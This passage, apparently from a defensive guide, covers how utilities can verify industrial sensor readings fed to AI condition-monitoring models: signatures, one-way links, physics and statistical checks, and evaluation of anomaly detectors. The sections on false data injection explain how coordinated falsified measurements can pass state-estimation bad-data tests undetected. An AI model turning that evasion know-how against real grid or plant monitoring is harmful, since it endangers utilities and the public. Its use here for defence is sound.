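Keys and certificates are a harder problem. A certificate is a digital document that links a key to a device, and it expires. Operators told CISA that an expired certificate could cause equipment to discard critical messages. CISA also found that neither the staff who run field devices nor the security team always had full responsibility for renewing certificates. CISA, the FBI and other agencies advise buyers in *Secure by Demand* (2025) to look for certificates that "fail loudly". The owner can also have the system keep any gas reading it cannot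 verify, mark it as unverified and alert someone. Discarding the reading would leave the kind of gap that gap-filling software hides.

Owners who cannot replace old equipment can "wrap" it by adding a gateway that signs the traffic between two parts of the network. A reading on the route described here crosses five links as it passes from sensor to monitor, gateway, SCADA, database and model. Wrapping the long-distance link between gateway and SCADA protects only that one. It is probably the right link to start with, since CISA advises owners to prioritize remote access paths, but a supplier who says "communications are secured" may mean only that this link is. An auditor should ask which device signs the reading and which device checks it.

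### What a valid signature proves

A signature proves that a reading came from a device with the right key and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the reading is true. An intruder who controls the signing device can have it sign a false value, which the receiver will accept.

This limit matters because intruders have repeatedly worked from inside controllers. Stuxnet ran on the controllers at Natanz, so a signature from them would have certified the recording. The same applies to the altered controller program that the FBI analysed in 2026. Signed firmware, which a device checks before it starts, makes some such changes harder, but it does not stop someone with valid engineering access from loading a different control program.

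A signature is still useful in an investigation. If a laboratory sample contradicts a reading with a valid signature, the cause lies in the signing device or before it. The engineer can then start at the monitor and leave the network and the database until later.

### One-way links and separate channels

Remote AI services create a new path into the plant because a supplier's computer needs the plant's data. One-way links close that path. *Data Diodes* (OT Security Notes, 2026) describes them as devices whose hardware enforces the direction of transfer. No one on the supplier's side can change that hardware, whereas an intruder who gains control of a firewall can rewrite its rules.

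Nothing can come back over a one-way link, so the receiver can't request that a lost message be resent, and a supplier's engineer can't use the link to adjust the monitor. The sender also gets no confirmation that its data arrived. Numbering the messages solves part of this problem, because a receiver that has readings 1041 and 1044 can detect that two are missing and mark the gap. A one-way link protects the plant from attacks from the model's side, but it passes false readings as readily as true ones, so it doesn't protect the model from a compromised plant.

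A separate channel helps with that second problem because it gives the reviewer an independent measurement. Weiss (2022), in an IEEE paper on process sensor monitoring, describes a project at a large industrial site where engineers collected the raw 4–20 mA signals on a network with no connection to the OT network. They found that more than half of the sensors were dead or out of calibration and that the feed pumps were performing poorly, none of which the plant's SCADA system had shown. Weiss estimates that these problems reduced net productivity by about 3%, so this kind of monitoring would be worthwhile even without an attacker.

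These findings come from one site, in a project Weiss helped to write up, and they concern faults rather than attacks. Weiss goes too far in calling the raw signal "ground truth". The current is the transmitter's output, so the transmitter with the wrong range in the earlier example would send the same wrong 12 mA down both channels. The comparison exposes only changes that occur after the transmitter. It also needs a tolerance for normal disagreement between the channels, and Weiss says nobody has yet defined one.

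Dale Peterson, a security consultant who organises a conference on industrial control systems, thinks it is hard to justify connecting every sensor to a second network. Peterson (2021) suggests research into whether monitoring 5% of sensors or fewer could be enough. He expects the best choice to be sensors spread across the process, not simply the most critical ones. For condition monitoring, a sensible start would be the readings the system relies on to report a machine as healthy.

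### The data store and the model's input

The database often holds the only complete history, so only one account, used by the program that collects the readings, should be able to write to it. Analysts, suppliers and the model need only read access. Many gas monitors also keep their own history, which a short program can compare with the database. The comparison is small, since a monitor that reports five gases six times a day produces about 900 values a month. A mismatch shows that something changed between the monitor and the database, but a match does not show that the monitor's readings were correct.

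The software that prepares data for the model may convert units, fill gaps and rescale values. An error or a deliberate change there alters the assessment while the values on the screen and in the database stay correct. The remedy is to save exactly what the model received, with the time and the model version. If the database holds 120 ppm and the saved input holds 12, the fault is in the preparation step and nobody needs to visit the transformer. CISA's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from December 2025, lists process models that drift over time among the risks of using AI in plants. Without saved inputs, an engineer would have trouble telling a drifting model from one that had received altered data.

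### Do the sensors themselves need authentication?

Almost nobody in this dispute claims that sensors are secure. WaterISAC's *ICS Cybersecurity Recommendations for Level 0 and Level 1 Devices* (2021) says that organisations struggle to decide how much priority to give them.

Weiss argues that controllers, screens, databases and AI models all accept the sensor's value as true, so a wrong value affects everything that relies on it. Network monitoring tools do not catch the error because the message looks normal. In Control Global's *The unaddressed cyber frontier* (2025), he describes how staff at nuclear plants missed cracks in pump shafts because the plants used the wrong type of vibration sensor. He adds that rules and standards leave the gap open. The cybersecurity standards for the North American grid exclude sensors, and representatives of the federal regulator and the standards body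 acknowledged at a March 2025 workshop that this needed to change. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will soon require security functions that, in his view, sensors cannot provide.

Peterson's argument rests on how easily an intruder can reach each device. An intruder who controls a PLC can falsify the readings of every sensor attached to it and can also send commands to the machinery. Securing a PLC that reads 40 sensors protects all 40 readings, while securing one sensor protects only its own reading, which an insecure PLC could still misreport. Sensors without their own network connection are hard to reach except in person or through a gateway, and the money is better spent on securing the gateway. In 2022, Peterson asked whether the lack of authentication needed attention within one to three years, and his answer "is and has been no". Dragos makes a related point in an opposing view that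 Weiss quotes in Control Global's *Sensors and Sensibility*: tampering with a sensor achieves nothing until an intruder has entered and moved through the plant's systems, and defenders can catch the intruder on the way.

Publicly known incidents support Peterson's view of where to begin, since the intruders mostly reached controllers that owners had exposed to the internet. Weiss's best examples are also faults, and authentication would have fixed none of them, because a badly calibrated sensor still reports the wrong value when its readings are signed. The examples are a better argument for checking measurements than for signing them.

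Peterson would generally secure PLCs that move equipment before those that only collect readings, because owners have other ways to detect bad data. This order suits machinery control better than condition-monitoring systems, which consist largely of devices that only collect readings. He makes an exception where bad data would be hard to detect and the consequences severe, and the gas readings of a utility's most important transformer probably qualify.

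Weiss and Peterson disagree less in practice than their articles suggest. Weiss accepts that suitable sensors are years away and recommends external monitoring in the meantime. Peterson wants any new sensor with its own network connection, such as a gas monitor, to have signed firmware, a proper administrator login and authenticated commands. If no secure model is available, Peterson would plan to replace the device in two to five years. An owner who orders a transformer with built-in monitoring should therefore check that the monitor can be replaced without touching the transformer.

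### The protections in the 2026 advisory

The FBI and CISA's most urgent advice on the Iranian-affiliated intrusions is to disconnect PLCs from the public internet and route any remote access through a secure gateway that controls and records it. They refer owners to *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) produced with agencies from six other countries. Cellular modems need strong authentication, updates and monitored logs, and the FBI and CISA suggest private cellular networks for remote sites. PLCs should accept connections only from authorised devices.

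Some PLCs have a physical switch with a "run" position that prevents remote changes to the program. The agencies advise owners to leave it there except during updates. In July they added that staff should check the program first, because the switch locks in whatever the PLC is running, which may include an intruder's changes. The switch also makes a site visit necessary for every legitimate change, which is a burden for a utility with distant pumping stations.

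The follow-up steps include replacing default passwords, requiring a second proof of identity for remote access, and keeping tested backups offline. Staff should check a backup for malicious changes before restoring it. The agencies also ask manufacturers not to charge extra for basic security features.

Nearly all of this advice concerns who can reach a controller and change it. The agencies do not recommend signed readings or mention sensor security, which fits the complaint in Weiss's *Sensors Converge presentation on process sensor cybersecurity considerations* that government advisories leave sensors out. The agencies' emphasis was reasonable for the intrusions they were responding to, but an owner who follows every step will still need a way to tell whether a reading is true.

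### An order of work for a small utility

A small utility may have two technicians and no security specialist. The steps below are ordered for a utility like this that relies on condition monitoring for a few expensive machines. They start with cheap work that blocks the most common attack route.

1. List every device that collects or forwards readings, including modems that contractors installed, and take them off the public internet. Ask any company that monitors equipment remotely to do the same and to describe its connection in writing.
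2. Replace default and shared passwords, close old accounts and require a second proof of identity for remote access.
3. Compare the program and settings of each PLC and monitor with a known good copy, correct any differences, and only then set the switches to "run". Store a tested backup offline.
4. Keep up regular laboratory samples for the most important transformers, with the results coming straight from the laboratory. This costs little and still works if an intruder gets past everything else.
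5. Restrict write access to the database, save the model's inputs and compare the monitors' own histories with the database each month.
6. Put signed firmware and signed messages into the specification for the next monitor, PLC or gateway, and name the person who will renew the certificates.
7. Consider a one-way link or a separate channel for the one or two machines whose loss the utility could not absorb.

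The first three steps follow the advisory and match the measures Peterson ranks above securing controllers and sensors: a protected boundary, two-factor remote access and the ability to recover. Signing comes sixth because it is expensive to add to old equipment and because an intruder who can log in to the monitor does not need to alter messages in transit. It costs much less to add when the utility is already buying new equipment. A utility whose devices already support signing should switch it on sooner, perhaps right after the third step.

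## Checking readings against physics and against each other

A signature or a locked cabinet makes a reading harder to change, but neither shows that the reading is true. To check it, an owner needs another way of knowing what the value should be, and physics often provides one. Oil that flows into a pipeline junction has to flow out, and a transformer gets hotter when it carries more load. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, give the example of a water tank. If an operator opens the intake valve and the level does not rise, then the valve, the command or the sensor is faulty, or someone is interfering with one of them.

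Checking readings against physics or against each other requires redundancy, meaning more measurements than the minimum needed to work out what is happening. Much of the theory about falsified measurements comes from work on power grids, which have a lot of redundancy, while a single transformer has far less.

### Three meters at a junction

Suppose one pipe brings oil into a junction and two take it away. The inlet meter reads 100 and the outlet meters read 60 and 40, so the flows balance. Each meter has a standard error of 1, which is the typical size of its random errors. All three errors affect the calculated difference between inflow and outflow, so the standard error of that difference is √(1² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.73.

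If someone changes the 60 to 52, the imbalance becomes 100 − 52 − 40 = 8, or 4.6 standard errors. Engineers usually square this figure and compare the result, 21.3, with the chi-squared distribution, which describes how large such squares become by chance. With a single balance, chance produces a value above 6.63 only 1% of the time, so at least one reading is almost certainly wrong.

Genuine readings will exceed the limit once in a hundred times, which means a false alarm about every 17 days with a set of readings every four hours. The alarm sounds only when the imbalance reaches about 4.5, so an error of 2 or 3 in one meter will usually go undetected.

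The test does not identify the wrong meter either, because an inlet meter reading 8 too high would produce the same imbalance. A second meter on the first outlet would show which one is wrong. If it reads 60, the remaining three readings agree only when the 52 is left out. An owner therefore needs one spare reading to detect a single false value and two to locate it.

All of this works only if the other meters' readings have not been falsified. Urbina and colleagues recommend stating which devices must be trusted for a check to work, which they call its trust model. If all three meters report through one gateway, that gateway must be trusted too, because someone who controls it could make the readings balance.

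### State estimation and its bad-data test

Grid control centres apply the same idea to thousands of readings. They want to know the voltage at every bus (a point where lines meet) and its phase angle, which is how far the alternating voltage there runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference point. Meters mostly measure other things, such as the power flowing along lines, so the centres calculate the voltages and angles from those measurements using the equations that connect them. This is called state estimation.

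There are more measurements than unknowns, and because every meter has some error, no solution fits them all exactly. The program chooses the solution with the smallest sum of squared residuals, the differences between measured and estimated values, giving precise meters more weight. In the junction example it would spread the imbalance of 8 evenly and estimate the flows as 97.3 in and 54.7 and 42.7 out. Each meter then has a residual of about 2.7, and the squares of the three residuals add up to 21.3, the same figure as before.

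The bad-data test compares that sum with a chi-squared limit, which depends on the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns (3 − 2 = 1 at the junction). If the sum is too large, the program deletes the measurement with the largest residual relative to its normal size and repeats the estimate, continuing until the test passes. Chu, Pinceti and colleagues (2021) built this sequence into a simulated control room in *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures*. The method works well when one meter fails, but several related errors can give a good measurement the largest residual, and the program then deletes the wrong one.

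### The 2009 theorem

Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed in 2009 that some falsified measurements pass the test whatever limit is chosen. The full version of their paper is *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011). They proved that if someone takes genuine measurements that pass the test and changes each by exactly the amount it would differ if the grid were in another possible state, the residuals stay the same. The altered measurements therefore also pass, and the program reports the false state.

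Residuals measure how much readings disagree with one another and with the grid model, so falsified readings that agree with both leave no residual to detect. A stricter limit on residuals would not catch them and would only raise more false alarms about genuine readings.

The theorem requires the attacker to know the grid's current layout and the electrical properties of its lines. This information changes with maintenance and outages, and normally only control centres have it. The attacker also has to change the right group of measurements together, and many meters are in protected substations. The proof covers a simplified linear model of the grid, and Liu and colleagues expected the attack to have less effect on large grids, where that model is less accurate. In their simulation of a 300-bus grid with 1,122 meters, controlling ten meters was usually enough to falsify one chosen unknown.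 They add that experienced operators might still notice something odd.

Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, tested whether consistently falsified readings would also pass the checks in real control-room software, which uses the full nonlinear equations. They ran the software on a virtual network of 14 substations. With a detailed model of that network, they changed readings directly in the software's database. When they falsified a single power-flow reading, the software detected and removed it once the error exceeded about 30 MW. When they changed seven readings from five substations so that the readings agreed with each other, errors of up to 150 MW passed on a line with a nominal flow of 260 MW.

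The false data left traces elsewhere in the software. Contingency analysis, which warns of problems that would follow if a component failed, normally gave 2 warnings on this network. It gave 10 with an error of 100 MW and 27 with an error of 150 MW. At 200 MW the estimator could not find a solution. An operator who saw 27 warnings on a quiet day would have good reason to look for a cause, even though the bad-data test had found nothing.

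### Protected meters, independent sensors and varied operation

The theorem also implies that an owner can defend against the attack by securing enough measurements to determine the whole state of the grid, because any false state will then contradict at least one of them. This requires at least as many secured measurements as there are unknowns. The minimum is two of the three meters at the junction, and about 300 of the 1,122 measurements in the linear model of the 300-bus grid, provided the owner chooses the right ones.

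Few utilities could secure that many at once, but they can decide which meters to secure first by ranking measurements by the smallest number of readings that would have to change to falsify each one unnoticed. Teixeira and colleagues calculated this number and found that about a third of the measurements needed only three or four changes, another third needed six to ten, and the rest needed more than twenty or could not be falsified unnoticed at all. Adding every possible meter raised the numbers but did not make any of the vulnerable measurements safe.

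Independent sensors are a second remedy. A phasor measurement unit measures voltage and phase angle directly and timestamps the result using satellite time. Liu and colleagues cite work that used these units to add a check on measurements that had none. According to *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2024), such upgrades can be expensive, and false satellite signals can mislead the units.

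Their survey covers moving target defence, a different approach in which operators deliberately vary how they run the grid. Devices on some transmission lines can adjust the line's reactance, which helps determine how much power it carries. False data that an attacker prepared from the old values then no longer fit the model, so the residual rises. Operators can also vary which meters the estimate uses.

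Varying the grid's settings costs money because it moves the grid away from its cheapest settings, and it can affect voltage stability. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) reports that settings that detect more attacks generally cost more. Early designs chose the changes at random and could not guarantee any detection rate. Intruders who notice the changes may study the grid again, and *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) criticises most existing designs for using a single fixed plan for each operating condition.

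### Physical watermarking

Physical watermarking exposes replayed readings. In the usual method, which *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes, the controller adds a small random signal to its commands, and the defender checks that the readings respond to it. Replayed readings fail this check because they contain the response to an earlier signal.

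The random signal disturbs the process slightly. Researchers therefore judge a design by how fast it detects replay attacks and how much it reduces control quality, as *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) explains. The method suits equipment that a controller adjusts constantly, and *DynaMark* (2025) applies it to industrial machine tools.

A transformer owner can do something similar by hand. An engineer picks a time at random, runs the cooling fans for two hours and looks for a dip in the oil temperature record. If there is no dip, the fans did not run, the sensor is stuck or the record is not live. The engineer should choose the time outside the plant's systems, because malware on the controller, as at Natanz, could see any signal the controller generated. A dip shows only that the reading is current, since a sensor that reads 10 °C too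 low would show the same dip.

### How realistic the conditions are

Sceptics argue that someone able to meet the theorem's conditions would have easier ways to do harm, and Teixeira and colleagues concede that an attacker with the resources they assumed could probably do worse things to the grid. The most detailed case for scepticism is *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). Under the N-1 rule, operators run large grids so that they can survive the loss of any one component. Chu, Zhang and colleagues simulated a 2,000-bus grid modelled on Texas and gave an imaginary attacker full knowledge of the control-room software.

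The false data did not overload any line in normal operation. Of 25 lines and transformers that would already be close to their limits during an outage, the attacker could overload 8, mostly by less than 10%, and only if a particular other component failed. In one example, the attacker had to control measurements at more than 800 buses. Chu and colleagues point out that an attacker who could also cause the outage could trip several lines without false data.

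In one case in the same simulation, however, the operators' screen showed a secure grid when an outage would have overloaded five components. Nobody in the control room could have known that the grid had lost its safety margin. The knowledge condition may also be easier to meet than it looked in 2009. Lakshminarayana and colleagues note that the intruders in Ukraine in 2015 spent months gathering information, and that researchers have shown ways to learn a grid's model from its recorded measurements.

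Compromising hundreds of separate meters is hard, but an attacker who gets into a database that holds all their values can change them there, as Teixeira and colleagues did. None of the real intrusions described earlier involved falsified state estimation, so the sceptics are probably right that such an attack is a remote danger for a well-run grid.

Their argument is much less reassuring about equipment health. The N-1 rule limits what a false power flow can do to the lines, but it doesn't stop one transformer from overheating while its temperature reading looks normal. A grid estimate also relies on hundreds of readings that have to agree, whereas the assessment of one transformer may rely on about ten, often from the same cabinet, which are much easier for an attacker to keep consistent.

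### Small offsets that last

The tests so far judge one set of readings at a time, so they miss an error too small to stand out. If the error lasts, its effects add up. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the residuals:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + r(t) − k)

Here r(t) is the latest residual in standard deviations, k is an allowance that the test subtracts each time, and the alarm sounds when the running total S exceeds a limit h. When the readings are genuine, the allowance keeps pulling the total back towards zero. A second total with the sign of r reversed catches readings that are too low.

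If the allowance is 0.5, the limit is 5, and a false offset adds one standard deviation to every reading, then each reading adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the total on average, and the total reaches 5 after about ten readings. The online textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the exact averages and compares them with those of an ordinary control chart, which sounds an alarm when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from normal.

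| Lasting offset (standard deviations) | Readings to alarm, ordinary chart | Readings to alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects an offset of one standard deviation about four times as fast as an ordinary control chart, and gives fewer false alarms. The ordinary chart is slightly faster for large offsets, so many plants run both. iTeh's *Control charts* describes ISO 7870-4, the international standard for CUSUM, which covers how to construct the test and choose its limits. Urbina and colleagues found that tests that take past readings into account detect attacks better than tests that look only at the current reading.

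No such test can rule out falsification. Urbina and colleagues write in a companion paper that an intruder who wants to stay hidden can follow the expected behaviour closely and add only a little false information at a time. It therefore helps an owner to estimate how large an error could persist and what harm it could do.

In a large fleet, these settings can produce too many false alarms. A utility that monitors five gases on 200 transformers every four hours has 1,000 charts and 6,000 readings a day. At one false alarm per 465 readings, it would get about 13 false alarms a day, and staff would soon ignore them. By a standard approximation, raising the limit from 5 to 8 makes false alarms about 20 times rarer, or fewer than one a day. Detecting a one-standard-deviation offset then takes about 16 readings instead of 10, which is one extra day for these monitors.

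These figures assume that the error in each reading is independent of the error in the one before. Gas readings often violate this assumption because they rise and fall with the oil temperature over the day, so a run of high values will push up the total without any fault or falsification. Using daily averages or temperature-corrected readings reduces the problem.

### Oil temperature against load

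A transformer's load heats its oil in a predictable way. The IEEE's loading guide gives the rise of the top oil above the surrounding air, once the load has been steady for several hours, as

rise = rated rise × ((K²R + 1) / (R + 1))ⁿ

where K is the load as a fraction of the rated load, R is the ratio of the losses caused by load to the losses at no load, and n depends on the cooling (0.9 with fans running). Suppose the rated rise is 50 °C, R is 5 and the transformer carries 80% of its rated load. The bracket is (0.64 × 5 + 1) / 6 = 0.70, and 0.70 to the power 0.9 is 0.725, so the rise is about 36 °C. On a 20 °C day the top oil should be near 56 °C.

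If the monitor reports 50 °C, the residual is −6 °C. Its significance depends on how closely the formula has matched this unit in the past. If daily comparisons usually scatter by 2 °C, 6 °C is three standard deviations, and a CUSUM would detect a lasting error of that size in about three days. With a scatter of 5 °C, it would take about eight. Either delay is short enough for detection to be useful, because ageing builds up over years.

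If a reading is too high, the engineer should check the cooling before suspecting the data, because a blocked cooler or a failed fan would also cause it.

The comparison also defends against replay without any extra measures. Load and weather change from day to day, so last week's temperatures will not fit this week's load. But the load and air temperature should reach the check by separate routes. State estimation supplies a load figure backed by meters elsewhere on the grid, and a weather service can supply the air temperature. If the load, air temperature and oil temperature all come through the transformer's own gateway, their agreement is only weak evidence that any of them is genuine.

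Winding temperature can be a misleading check on oil temperature. On many transformers, no sensor touches the winding, and the displayed winding temperature is calculated from the oil temperature and the load current. It will therefore agree with a false oil temperature.

### Online gas values against laboratory samples

No formula predicts how much gas a healthy transformer should contain, so the main check on a gas monitor is a laboratory sample. The engineer divides the online reading from the time of sampling by the laboratory result and watches for a change in this ratio from one sample to the next.

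The monitor described earlier read methane about 20% below the laboratory for three years and then read 60% below. Suppose the utility had taken a sample every quarter, so it has 12 past ratios of monitor to laboratory readings, with an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Because 12 ratios give only a rough estimate of the normal scatter, the limit for a new ratio should come from the t-distribution, which allows for this. It puts the 1% limit at 3.2 standard deviations from the average, so any ratio below 0.54 is suspicious. The new ratio of 0.40 is well below that.

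With only four past pairs, the limit widens to 6.5 standard deviations and the lowest acceptable ratio is 0.28, so the same ratio of 0.40 would pass. Many utilities sample once a year and would need over a decade to collect 12 pairs. An owner can collect them faster by sampling monthly in the first year after installing a monitor, which is worth doing before anything looks wrong.

CUSUM is of little use here because ten quarterly samples take two and a half years to collect, whereas a gas monitor takes ten readings in less than two days. Small, lasting errors in gas readings will therefore often go unnoticed, and the laboratory check mainly protects against large ones.

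In a sealed transformer, most of the gas stays in the oil until somebody treats the oil, so an oil sample shows what has built up over the past months, including any period when the online values were false. Transformers that breathe outside air lose some of the gas, especially hydrogen. Temperature leaves no comparable record, so a correct reading today does not show that last month's readings were correct. Oil treatment reduces the gas levels to near zero, so the engineer should take a sample just before the treatment as well as after it.

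The laboratory can make mistakes too. If the technician fills two syringes at each visit, the engineer can check whether a strange result repeats. Taking some samples on dates that are not in the maintenance system also helps, for the same reason that auditors make unannounced visits.

### Sister units against each other

Machines of the same design that work side by side share their load and weather, so an engineer can compare their readings without a formula. Suppose a bank of three single-phase transformers shows top-oil temperatures of 58, 57 and 49 °C, and the units normally differ by about 1.5 °C. The third reading is 8 °C below the middle value, more than five times the normal difference. With only two units, the engineer could not tell which reading to doubt.

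The comparison fails when something affects every unit in the same way. A supplier's software update could change the scaling on all three monitors, and a shared design defect could damage all three transformers. Fans running on only one unit, or a wall shading it, can also cause a real temperature difference. Gas levels are harder to compare than temperatures because they depend on each unit's history, so engineers should compare how fast the gases are rising.

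Pump and turbine readings can also be checked against those from nearby equipment, which for a single pump can be the electricity meter. A pump that moves 0.10 cubic metres of water a second against a head of 50 metres does about 49 kW of useful work, so if its motor draws 70 kW, the pump and motor are 70% efficient. At the same head and power, a flow reading of 0.14 cubic metres a second would imply 98% efficiency, which no real pump and motor achieve, so at least one of the flow, pressure and power readings must be wrong.

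### Where redundancy is too thin

Readings can be checked against each other only when there are more measurements than unknowns. The 300-bus grid has nearly four meters for each unknown in the linear model, but an online monitor that reports five gases provides five measurements of five unknowns. The residual is therefore zero whatever the monitor reports, and a more sophisticated test cannot change that. Because one instrument measures all five gases, a simultaneous rise in them is not independent confirmation.

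| Reading | What can check it | Where the check is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Load current | Meters elsewhere on the grid, through state estimation | Little, if the grid has plenty of meters nearby |
| Top-oil temperature | Load and weather, sister units, a gauge on the tank | Errors smaller than the formula's usual scatter |
| Winding temperature | A direct sensor in the winding, if there is one | Often a calculation from the oil temperature |
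| Dissolved gases | Laboratory samples, sometimes a second monitor | Nothing between samples |
| Pump flow | Motor power and pressure | Wear can look like a meter error |
| Bearing vibration | A technician's handheld instrument, bearing temperature | Temperature may rise only late in a failure |
| Pipeline flow | The balance between inlet and outlet meters | Small errors, changes in the amount stored in the pipe |

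Learned detectors can find patterns among these readings that no formula describes, but they can't create an independent measurement where none exists. Many transformers have one other safeguard for dissolved gases, a mechanical relay that collects gas bubbles and can disconnect the unit. The relay works without the monitor, but it reacts to severe faults and gives little warning of slow ones.

If false gas readings begin at a random moment and the utility samples once a year, they will go undetected for six months on average and up to twelve. An engineer who thinks a fault in a particular transformer could become dangerous within three months should sample it at least every three months, however good the online monitor is.

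## Using trained anomaly detectors and judging their accuracy figures

A trained anomaly detector can learn relations between readings that no formula describes, such as how the vibration, bearing temperature and power draw of a particular pump vary together over a year. Published accuracy figures for such detectors often exceed 95%, but even correct figures can be a poor guide to how a detector would perform in the owner's plant.

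### From normal data to an alarm

Engineers usually train an anomaly detector only on data recorded while the equipment was working normally. A forecasting detector takes the last few sets of readings and predicts the next one. A reconstruction detector, usually an autoencoder, compresses a set of readings into a few numbers and tries to rebuild the original from them. *Cybersecurity Enhancement of Transformer Differential Protection Using Machine Learning* (Jahromi, Jahromi and colleagues, 2020) describes an autoencoder built to protect transformers, which reduces 288 current measurements to 16 numbers and expands those to 288 again. It can rebuild the measurements accurately only when they follow patterns in its training data.

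Either way, the result is a set of residuals, which the detector combines into one score. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, use a long-established score that takes into account which residuals normally move together. Suppose a model predicts the oil temperatures of two sister transformers, with a typical error of 2 °C for each. The errors have a correlation of 0.9, because a wrong weather figure affects both predictions. If a and b are the two residuals divided by 2 °C, the score is

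(a² + b² − 2 × 0.9ab) / (1 − 0.9²)

When both transformers are 2 °C warmer than predicted, the score is 0.2/0.19, or about 1. When one is 2 °C warmer and the other 2 °C cooler, the score is 3.8/0.19, or 20. Neither residual is unusual on its own, so a separate limit on each temperature would miss the second case.

The last step is to set a threshold. The engineers run the detector on normal data that it did not train on, and choose a score that only a small share of those data exceed. *PhaseNet++* (2026), for example, uses the 99th percentile, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1% as long as future normal data resemble past normal data. A lower threshold catches more falsified readings but also causes more false alarms.

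An alarm means only that the data differ from what the detector learned. A worn bearing, a new operating mode and a falsified reading can all raise the anomaly score.

### Classifiers trained on labelled attacks

A classifier is trained to separate normal operation from attacks using examples of both. This often gives better figures, but somebody has to supply the attacks, and the classifier may learn to detect only those. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A False Sense of Security?*, using recordings from a small gas pipeline with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. The recordings contain 35 types of attack in seven categories. The researchers removed one category at a time from the training data and measured how much of it three published classifiers could still detect.

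When the researchers left commands that change the controller's settings out of the training data, a random forest's detection rate for them fell from 97.8% to 2.2%. Falsified readings were easier to recognise, probably because the two categories that contain them resemble each other, but one classifier still caught only 39.6% of one of these categories. When the researchers removed only single attack types, the three classifiers mostly kept detecting the simpler falsified pressures, but they largely missed an attack whose values lay mainly within the pipeline's normal range unless they had trained on it. The attacks they recognised without having trained on them included pressures such as 0 and 6.9 × 10³¹, which a simple range limit would also catch.

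The false readings that matter most for equipment health are plausible values inside the normal range, so the result is a serious warning about detectors trained on attack examples. However, it covers only three classifiers and one very simple plant.

Elsisi, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Secured Online Monitoring for Digitalized GIS Against Cyber-Attacks*, built a classifier for gas-insulated switchgear, high-voltage switching equipment in a sealed, gas-filled housing. It sorts readings into three insulation defects and a cyberattack class, and it recognised 99.75% of the attack class. The researchers used 80% of a single set of 7,986 samples for training and the rest for testing, so the test attacks came from the same collection as the training attacks. Like most of the transformer classifiers described earlier, it has no class for healthy equipment, so its accuracy does not show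 how often it would mistake a healthy unit's readings for an attack.

A classifier of the same kind for transformers, which also labels cyberattacks, was 94.36% accurate in its ordinary test and 92.58% accurate with cyberattacks and a 5% uncertainty in the data. Here too, an owner should ask whether the test included an attack unlike those in training and how the model classified healthy units.

### Results on three test beds

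Most detector research uses recordings from three test beds, where researchers attacked real or partly simulated equipment under controlled conditions. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) describes all three. SWaT is a six-stage water treatment plant in Singapore, and WADI is a water distribution network that SWaT can supply. HAI combines a boiler, a turbine and a water treatment process with simulated power generation.

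Shi and colleagues ran five published detectors on these recordings. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen moment during an attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal moment. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Test bed | Attacks | Share of test data under attack | AUC, worst to best of five detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
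| SWaT | 36 in four days | 12.1% | 0.43 to 0.89 |
| WADI | 15 in two days | 5.8% | 0.45 to 0.89 |
| HAI | 50 | 4.0% | 0.84 to 0.91 |

Shi and colleagues used a version of HAI with slightly fewer variables than the one in the table. No detector was best on all three datasets. NSIBF had the highest AUC on WADI and the lowest on HAI.

Some attacks are probably too small for any detector trained on normal data to catch. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.832 on SWaT but only 0.615 on WADI, which was still the highest WADI score among the methods it compared. The WADI score was lower partly because three of that dataset's 15 attacks changed readings by less than one standard deviation of the normal noise.

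The most useful finding for an owner is that a detector can give far more false alarms than its threshold was set to allow. Shi and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that 1% of its normal training data exceeded it. On later normal data from SWaT, four of the five detectors flagged about 80% of all moments, while the fifth flagged 1.3%. The plant's normal behaviour had shifted between the two recordings, which were only days apart. A detector with the same problem on a fleet of 500 transformers would flag about 400 healthy units a day. On HAI, where normal behaviour was much steadier, a threshold meant to give 0.5% false alarms gave 2.19%.

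Regularly updating a detector's model of normal behavior can help, but as with any moving baseline, the updated model can come to include an attack as normal. On SWaT, which includes a ten-hour attack, updating every hour from the previous 12 hours of data reduced the best detector's AUC from 0.89 to 0.52, even though the researchers paused updates while alarms were frequent. On WADI, updating raised the AUC of three weak detectors by 0.20 to 0.34. Across all 15 combinations, updating only where residuals on the new data had risen sharply gave an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.75 without updates and 0.76 with updates everywhere. However, the researchers used the complete recording to decide where to update, which an operator does not have when making that decision.

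### How a random detector scores 0.97

Many papers report much higher F1 scores on the same recordings, often because they use a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any moment during an attack, the rule counts every moment of that attack as detected. The rationale is that one alarm may be enough for staff to react.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of point adjustment in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* by giving every moment a random score. With point adjustment, the random scores achieved an F1 score of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI. Without it, they achieved 0.216 and 0.109, about what a detector would get by flagging every moment.

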